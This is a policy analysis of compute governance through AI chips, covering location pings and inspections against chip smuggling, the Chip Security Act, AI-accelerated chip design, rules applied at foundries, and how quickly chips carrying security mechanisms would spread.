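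Inspectors can be deceived too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for equipment already sent to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who meets them, test whether the equipment works, and examine the labels for tampering. An inspector could also ask each machine for a signed reply, which a replica could not give.

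CSET therefore recommends a central ping system, with inspections to investigate its leads. At first, each company could choose any method that meets the four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could require whichever worked best. One organisation would be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. CSET suggests that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This seems sensible, because a chip firm may lose a large customer by reporting it for smuggling.

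CSET supports the idea with reservations. It expects location verification to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that "significant shortcomings" limit its net value and have received too little attention. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what, a problem better pings would not fix. A chip in Singapore might be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also considers real-time tracking infeasible at scale, but this objection is weaker because a regulator looking for smuggled chips could manage with a check every day or week.

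### Fleet Intelligence

Chip firms have begun to track their own products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report, based on two sources, that Google's parent company Alphabet tracks its in-house AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft. Tracking is easier for Alphabet than for an exporter because Alphabet owns both the chips and the data centres.

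Nvidia's customers use its Fleet Intelligence tool to monitor the chips they own, and Nvidia says the tool also lets them verify the chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and by 30 November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The rule that Nvidia announced that day covers non-US neoclouds, which are specialist companies that rent out AI computing power. Nvidia will also continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

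The new requirement should make the tool much more useful. When its use is voluntary, a missing report means little, because the customer may never have installed the software. Once every foreign neocloud has to use it, a missing report is a reason to question the neocloud. But the rule applies only to neoclouds, so it doesn't cover a shell company that buys servers through a reseller and never rents them out. In November the tool covered 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are estimated to have taken into China in two years.

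Nvidia's position has changed under political pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once told reporters that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal reports. Nvidia announced its new rules the same week (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). A regulator should probably not rely on a voluntary programme that the company could relax once Congress loses interest.

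### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the Senate version covered high-performance AI chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

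The House committee's text of March 2026 leaves much to the Commerce Department. Within a year, the department must require a mechanism that reliably verifies whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip, but only as far as is practicable and with techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. Pings are one of about four options. Rehman points out that the department could instead accept on-site inspections, which are "periodic" in the text but need not be random or unannounced. An owner who knows the date of an inspection has time to prepare, but the department could fix this by requiring random dates when it writes the rules.

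The same text applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip that has stayed in one data centre under the same owner since 2025 therefore seems to fall outside it. The department might still choose a method that works on older chips, but the bill would not require it to.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the article, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and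 Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm Foster's account.

Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, since he wants the bill to pass and is recalling a conversation, but it fits what others have shown. He trained as a physicist and has designed chips, and independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products. The H100 demonstration and Fleet Intelligence also support his account. The association's claim of "untested" is easier to defend than "infeasible". Nobody has published a large trial of pings against people trying to evade them, but the bill asks only for feasible techniques and would accept inspections.

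Supporters and critics also disagree about who should see the data. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group backing the bill, argues that the bill would not lead to government surveillance, because chip companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects customers' privacy but leaves each chip company to judge evidence against its own customers. CSET's certified third party would be a reasonable compromise because it could keep routine data from the government without leaving the chip company to decide whether to report a customer. It would probably do less to reassure foreign buyers who already suspect American chips of containing backdoors.

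The bill has come close to becoming law as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it and two other bills on exports to China to the act. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

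On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the chip measures to the defense bill. He had not backed them before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that the bill could appear within days, and that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The final wording could still differ from the March text. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the same deadline, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

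Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Someone would have to verify a chip's licence before it could connect. Because licences would control chips as well as locate them, they would pose a greater risk to law-abiding data centres than location checks do.

### Which parts depend on the chip's design

Much of a ping system is outside the chip, and different people are responsible for each part:

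| Part | Who has to get it right | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key and signing circuit | Chip designer and manufacturer | Make replies invalid, or expose the key so that another device can answer |
| Firmware or software that answers pings | Chip firm, which can update it | Slow the reply, so that the chip seems farther away |
| Landmark servers | Whoever operates them | Give wrong distances for many chips at once |
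| Register of chips and approved locations | Exporters, resellers and BIS | Leave a chip out, so that nobody notices when it disappears |
| Follow-up visits | Inspectors | Mistake a replica for a working server |

The chip only signs a number, and a server that the owner does not control times its reply, so the chip does not calculate its own location. This makes pings much less exposed to design errors than an on-chip counter, which could sign a false total without anyone noticing. A mistake by an AI tool could break the signing circuit or slow it down, but neither error could make a chip in China seem to be in Singapore. If the circuit were broken, the first ping would fail. If it were slow, the chip would seem too far away and an inspector would investigate.

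A mistake that exposed the key, such as a badly designed random number generator that might produce guessable keys, would be more serious because anyone with the key could produce valid signatures. Regulators have less reason to worry that AI caused such a flaw in chips already in use. The H100 went on sale in 2022, before agents could write whole circuits, and outsiders have had years to scrutinize its key and signing circuits. Those circuits may still have flaws, and Tee and Happel are concerned about physical attacks, but a new AI design tool can't add flaws to a finished chip.

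This advantage will shrink as firms replace their chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is secure enough, and suggests that location checks may need new chips. The designers of those chips might reuse the old security circuits or have an AI agent write new ones. A regulator should therefore ask where the key generator and signing circuit came from. If they have changed, the regulator should have someone other than the chip firm check them again, which is much less work than reviewing a whole AI chip.

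According to the same paper, adding location checks to a flexHEG device would probably take less than a year, because its secure processor could run them. The paper also notes that a strong flexHEG would make these checks unnecessary, since a regulator who could enforce rules on a chip remotely would have little need to know its location. But flexHEG needs new circuits, so it would depend far more on the chip's designers than a ping does.

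## Working out which chips the rules reach and for how long

A mechanism that needs new circuits works only on chips that contain them. A regulator who has approved a flexHEG device or an on-chip counter still has to find out who else makes AI chips and how long chips without the mechanism will stay in use. AI-assisted design may increase the number of chip designers, but it may also get new mechanisms into production sooner.

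### Whether cheaper design means more designers

Nvidia and most other AI chip companies are "fabless": they design chips and pay a foundry to make them. Ricursive, where AlphaChip's lead authors now work, wants its customers to be "designless" too. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, such a customer would bring an idea and get back a design ready for manufacture. SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026) reports that the company raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, with Nvidia's venture arm among the investors. Ricursive's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* (November 2026) describes the language model behind its design platform but no finished chip for a customer.

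In August 2026 another start-up, Architect Labs, announced Redwood, an AI accelerator that its AI system designed and verified in under two weeks. Two human architects wrote the specification. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* reports that the system wrote all the RTL code, tests and firmware, and that it can turn a changed specification into a new, verified design within 48 hours, apart from some slower runs on the whole chip. So far Redwood runs on a reprogrammable chip at 250 megahertz. Its headline result, 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, is a projection for a version made on an 8-nanometre process. The Jetson is a small computer for robots and drones, so Redwood does not yet compete with the chips that regulators worry about, though Architect Labs says the design can scale up to data-centre chips.

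*AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes a processor called Frostbite, which delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor in tests before manufacture. Frostbite is still some way from being a product that a data centre could buy.

Cognichip, which sells AI design software, works with companies that already make chips, such as Renesas and SiTime. It says that one engineer using its software took a 55-page specification through circuit design, testing and optimisation in a few days, work that would have taken a full team four to five months. It expects its customers to be able to develop two to three times as many chips a year. If that is right, the first effect of AI will be more designs from firms that regulators already know. A rule that names those firms would still cover the new designs, but an assessor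 who used to review ten designs a year might get 20 or 30.

The cost of developing a chip also keeps newcomers out. Cognichip puts the cost of one tape-out on an advanced process at $40 million to $100 million. According to AI Directory, it also claims it can cut the cost of developing a chip by more than 75%. Suppose a chip costs $300 million to design and $70 million to tape out. If AI cut the design cost by three quarters, the total would fall from $370 million to $145 million. A well-funded start-up could afford even the $370 million, and Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia* (2026) calls MatX one of a growing number of such companies. At $145 million, more start-ups could attempt a chip, but the number would probably be in the dozens rather than the thousands.

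Demand for AI chips seems to have attracted more designers so far than AI design tools have. *Arteris Crossed 1,000 Chip Design Starts* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a count by Arteris, which sells the circuits that move data around a chip. AI-related chips made up 4% of the projects its customers began in 2010–2014 and 50% of those they began in 2021–2025. Most of that rise must have come before agents could write whole circuits. The figures cover only one supplier's customers, and not every project becomes a chip. The big AI companies' own chips fit the same pattern. Google was making TPUs years before AlphaChip, and OpenAI relied on Broadcom as well as its own models for Jalapeño.

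A regulator can prepare for new chip designers by defining the covered chips by performance instead of listing companies. US export controls already do this, as Ansari notes, so a new designer's chip falls under them as soon as it is fast enough. The definition should not depend on whether a chip trains models. Jalapeño and Redwood are built to run models, and Ansari points out that extra computation while a model is running can make it more capable without further training.

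It is hard to say how much AI has helped Chinese chip designers, because the published evidence is mostly companies' own test results, such as NovaSilicon's. The United States has tried to restrict the design software. In May 2025 it told the leading vendors to stop selling to China without a licence, then dropped the requirement in July. Such controls can still matter when AI agents design chips, since even Architect Labs used commercial EDA tools to verify Redwood. But software can be copied, so rules on it are weaker than rules on factories.

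### A rule applied at the factory

Few companies can make AI chips, however many design them. Ansari reports that in 2023 TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the most advanced manufacturing, and that fewer than two dozen facilities made chips on processes below 14 nanometres. The fast memory that AI chips need also comes mostly from three companies, and advanced packaging is in short supply.

Governments could therefore forbid foundries to make any chip above a certain performance unless an independent assessor had approved its mechanism. One way to run such a rule would be:

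1. The designer gives the assessor the final layout file and the earlier versions needed to check it.
2. The assessor checks the mechanism, computes a fingerprint of the layout file and signs the fingerprint.
3. The foundry computes the fingerprint of the file it receives and makes the chip only if the two match.

The foundry would not have to understand the design, and an unknown company would face the same check as Nvidia. The difficulty is the assessor's workload. Any change to the layout changes the fingerprint, and a team that can produce a new design every 48 hours could produce 15 in a month. The assessor should accept only the version meant for tape-out. Requiring all designers to use the same ready-made security block would help even more. The assessor could check that block once and then examine only how each chip connects to it, although a flaw in the block would affect every designer's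 chips.

The rule would have to apply to the finished package as well as to each chip inside it, because designers increasingly combine several small chips in one product. It would not affect chips already sold, or designs like the current Redwood that run on reprogrammable chips. Reprogrammable chips are much slower than dedicated ones, so exempting them leaves only a minor gap for now.

Chinese factories are a much bigger problem for a factory rule. The sources that Ansari reviews disagree about how far behind these factories are. One calls Chinese manufacturing "generations behind" in important areas, while another describes Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation. A compulsory off-switch could have the same effect, since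 it would give foreign buyers another reason to want chips from a factory outside the scheme. The spread of factories would undermine a factory rule, even though such a rule is a good answer to the spread of chip designers.

### Comparing the timetables

*The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) put the time from starting a chip design to installing the chip in a data centre at 18 to 24 months. OpenAI's nine months for Jalapeño cover only the work up to tape-out, before manufacture and installation. If Cognichip's saving of four to five months applied to an AI chip, it would shorten the older timetable to 13 to 20 months. That saving is smaller than "months to days" suggests, because the chip must still be laid out, manufactured and tested.

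New mechanisms take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of five and a half to eight years for on-chip counting, the last four of which are deployment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for them to make up most of the stock. This range is probably shorter because the paper considers what governments could do with substantial political will.

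Ansari compares the longer timetable with how long the governments that now control chipmaking will be able to impose mechanisms. Ansari expects them to lose that power as other countries build factories and developers learn to train models on scattered chips, by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in an optimistic one. On-chip counting could be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, which would be too late in the first scenario and roughly one to four years early in the second. The 2032 and 2036 dates are scenarios, not forecasts, so a regulator should not treat a year's difference as decisive, but they do suggest that there is little time to spare.

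Work on flexHEGs, the most ambitious design, has hardly begun. *Can hardware save us from software* reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and that an early prototype was successfully demonstrated that month. When the paper was written, however, flexHEGs were not ready for deployment and no projects were active. Cognichip's figures put $4 million at no more than a tenth of the cost of one advanced tape-out.

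Faster chip design should get a security mechanism into chips sooner, because a circuit that misses the deadline for one chip has to wait for the next. If a firm starts a new chip every 24 months and the circuit is finished at a random moment, the average wait is 12 months. If the firm starts one every 12 months, the average wait falls to six. AI could also speed up the design of the circuit itself. It would do less to shorten the negotiations over what the circuit should do or the months that outside experts need to attack a prototype, and these could easily take up most of a four-year programme.

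### How quickly equipped chips replace the rest

The four years that Ansari allows for deployment can be checked with a simple calculation. Suppose the world's installed AI computing power grows *g*-fold each year, every new chip has the mechanism from the day of the mandate, and nobody retires old chips. After *t* years the total is *g*<sup>*t*</sup> times what it was on the first day. The old chips still supply one of those *g*<sup>*t*</sup> units, so

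share from equipped chips = 1 − *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>

If computing power doubles every year (*g* = 2), the total after two years is four times the original. Equipped chips supply three of the four units, or 75%.

It is reasonable to guess that the stock of AI chips doubles each year. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had doubled about every 12 months, and infer that it would take about a year to make as many chips as already existed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives a 500% rise in Nvidia's revenue over two years, which is a sixfold increase, or about 2.4-fold a year. If the stock of chips grew at that rate, chips made during those two years would make up 83% of it.

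Retiring old chips raises the covered share further. If every chip leaves service after three years and production has been doubling annually, the share is 0.75 ÷ (1 − 2<sup>−3</sup>), or 86%, after two years and 100% after three. So Ansari's four years look cautious for a regulator who would be satisfied with covering three quarters of the world's computing power. If deployment took two years instead, it would finish between mid-2030 and the end of 2032.

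Leading developers might switch even sooner. Davidson and colleagues point out that a new design can go into production within weeks, and that makers could fill the largest training clusters in less than a year by sending them more of their output.

The calculation changes if some makers are outside the mandate. When only a fraction *c* of new computing power has the mechanism,

share from equipped chips = *c* × (1 − *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>)

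and the share never exceeds *c*, however long the regulator waits. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* assumes that Nvidia supplies 80% of the world's AI computing power. The table shows what would happen if a mandate applied to Nvidia alone and its share stayed the same. The last column counts all the computing power without the mechanism, as a multiple of the world's total on the day of the mandate.

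| Years after the mandate | Share if all new chips are equipped, growth of 1.5 a year | Share if all new chips are equipped, growth of 2 a year | Share if 80% are equipped, growth of 2 a year | Computing power without the mechanism in the 80% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 40% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 56% | 75% | 60% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 94% | 75% | 4.0 |

From a regulator's point of view, one of the last two columns improves over time while the other worsens. After four years the mandate covers 75% of computing power, but the amount outside it is four times what the whole world had when the mandate began. A developer who wants to avoid oversight needs only enough chips for one project, so the amount outside may matter more than the share inside. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* puts world output at the equivalent of about 5 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A cluster of 100,000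 such chips would be 2% of that.

The best argument for a rule at the factory is that it could cover far more than 80% of new chips, because TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia's competitors. If the rule covered 95%, the computing power not covered after four years would be 1.75 times the original total instead of four times.

### If AI speeds up chip technology

These figures assume steady growth. Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen if AI took over the research that improves AI. They describe three feedback loops:

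- In the software loop, AI writes better training methods, which produce better AI. The main delay is the three months or so needed to train a new model.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips make AI more capable, and it then improves the chips again. Each round takes many months, because factories have to adopt the new technology and make a stock of chips.
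- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which takes years.

They expect software to come first because much of the knowledge in chip research passes between specialists and never reaches an AI company's training data, and because researchers have to test many ideas in physical experiments. Today's design agents cover only part of the second loop, which also includes the manufacturing research done at TSMC and ASML.

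Davidson and colleagues think there is about a 65% chance that the chip technology loop could keep accelerating by itself once AI does all the work in it, and a 75% chance that it could in combination with software. They base this on history, in which each doubling of hardware research effort has led to roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. They expect that doubling the thinking alone, without more laboratories and equipment, would lead to fewer doublings, but still more than one. The percentages leave out obstacles such as regulation and war, so the real chance is lower.

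Acceleration would raise *g*, increasing both the benefit of having a mechanism ready and the harm from a delay. If computing power grew tenfold a year, chips with the mechanism would supply 90% of it a year into the mandate. But if the mechanism were a year late, the stock of chips without it would be ten times as large when the mandate began, compared with twice as large at today's growth rate.

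Better software would cause a different problem by making old chips more useful. If new methods halved the computation needed to train a given model every year, then after two years the chips left over from before the mandate could train a model that would once have needed four times as many chips. Ansari quotes a similar warning from Sastry, Heim and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that each year it becomes more feasible to reach a given level of performance with "less, cheaper, and more decentralized compute".

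A regulator could respond by lowering the performance threshold at which a chip needs a mechanism, but the rule would then reach more universities, small companies and eventually home computers. Lennart Heim has written some of the main papers in favour of governing AI through chips, but he, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield also caution, according to Ansari, that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench existing inequalities of power. This is a good reason to keep chip-based rules for the largest systems and to use other safeguards when smaller ones become dangerous.

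### Circuits that cannot be patched

A mechanism also has to last as long as the chips that carry it. Suppose a firm finalises a design at the end of 2028 and sells the chip throughout 2029 and 2030, and customers use each chip for three to five years. The last chips will retire between the end of 2033 and the end of 2035, so the circuits have to withstand attacks for five to seven years after the design is final. Firmware can be repaired during that time, but a signature-checking circuit can't. Ansari notes that Petrie lists quantum computers among the long-term threats to the cryptography in the proposed off-switches.

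AI makes those years riskier. Ansari cites research in which automated tools rediscovered weaknesses that people had found only by hand in the secure enclaves of small processors. In tests on OpenTitan by Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 spotted the effects of most of the bugs that ordinary simulation had missed. The designers should use such models too before tape-out, but their last chance to correct the circuits is in 2028, while an attacker can keep searching with the models of 2030 or 2034. This favours small circuits with a checked proof. Even a better model cannot find a counterexample to a true property, though it can still exploit whatever the proof leaves out.

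Designers can limit the damage by fixing as little as possible in the circuits, and numerical limits are an obvious thing to leave out. Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At that rate of doubling, training computation grows tenfold in about 20 months, which is less than the working life of one chip. A limit written into a permit or a firmware rule can be raised as computation grows. Leaving room for a second signature method would also let a regulator abandon the first if it became unsafe, but it would add circuitry to check.

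Fast chip design is an advantage when the circuits turn out to have a flaw. Suppose all new chips have carried the mechanism for two years, total computing power doubles annually, and someone then finds a flaw that firmware cannot fix. If a corrected chip takes two years to reach production, the flawed chips will by then supply 15 times the computing power that existed on the day of the mandate. If it takes one year, they will supply seven times the mandate-day amount. In both cases, corrected chips would need two years from the start of production to reach 75% of total computing power.
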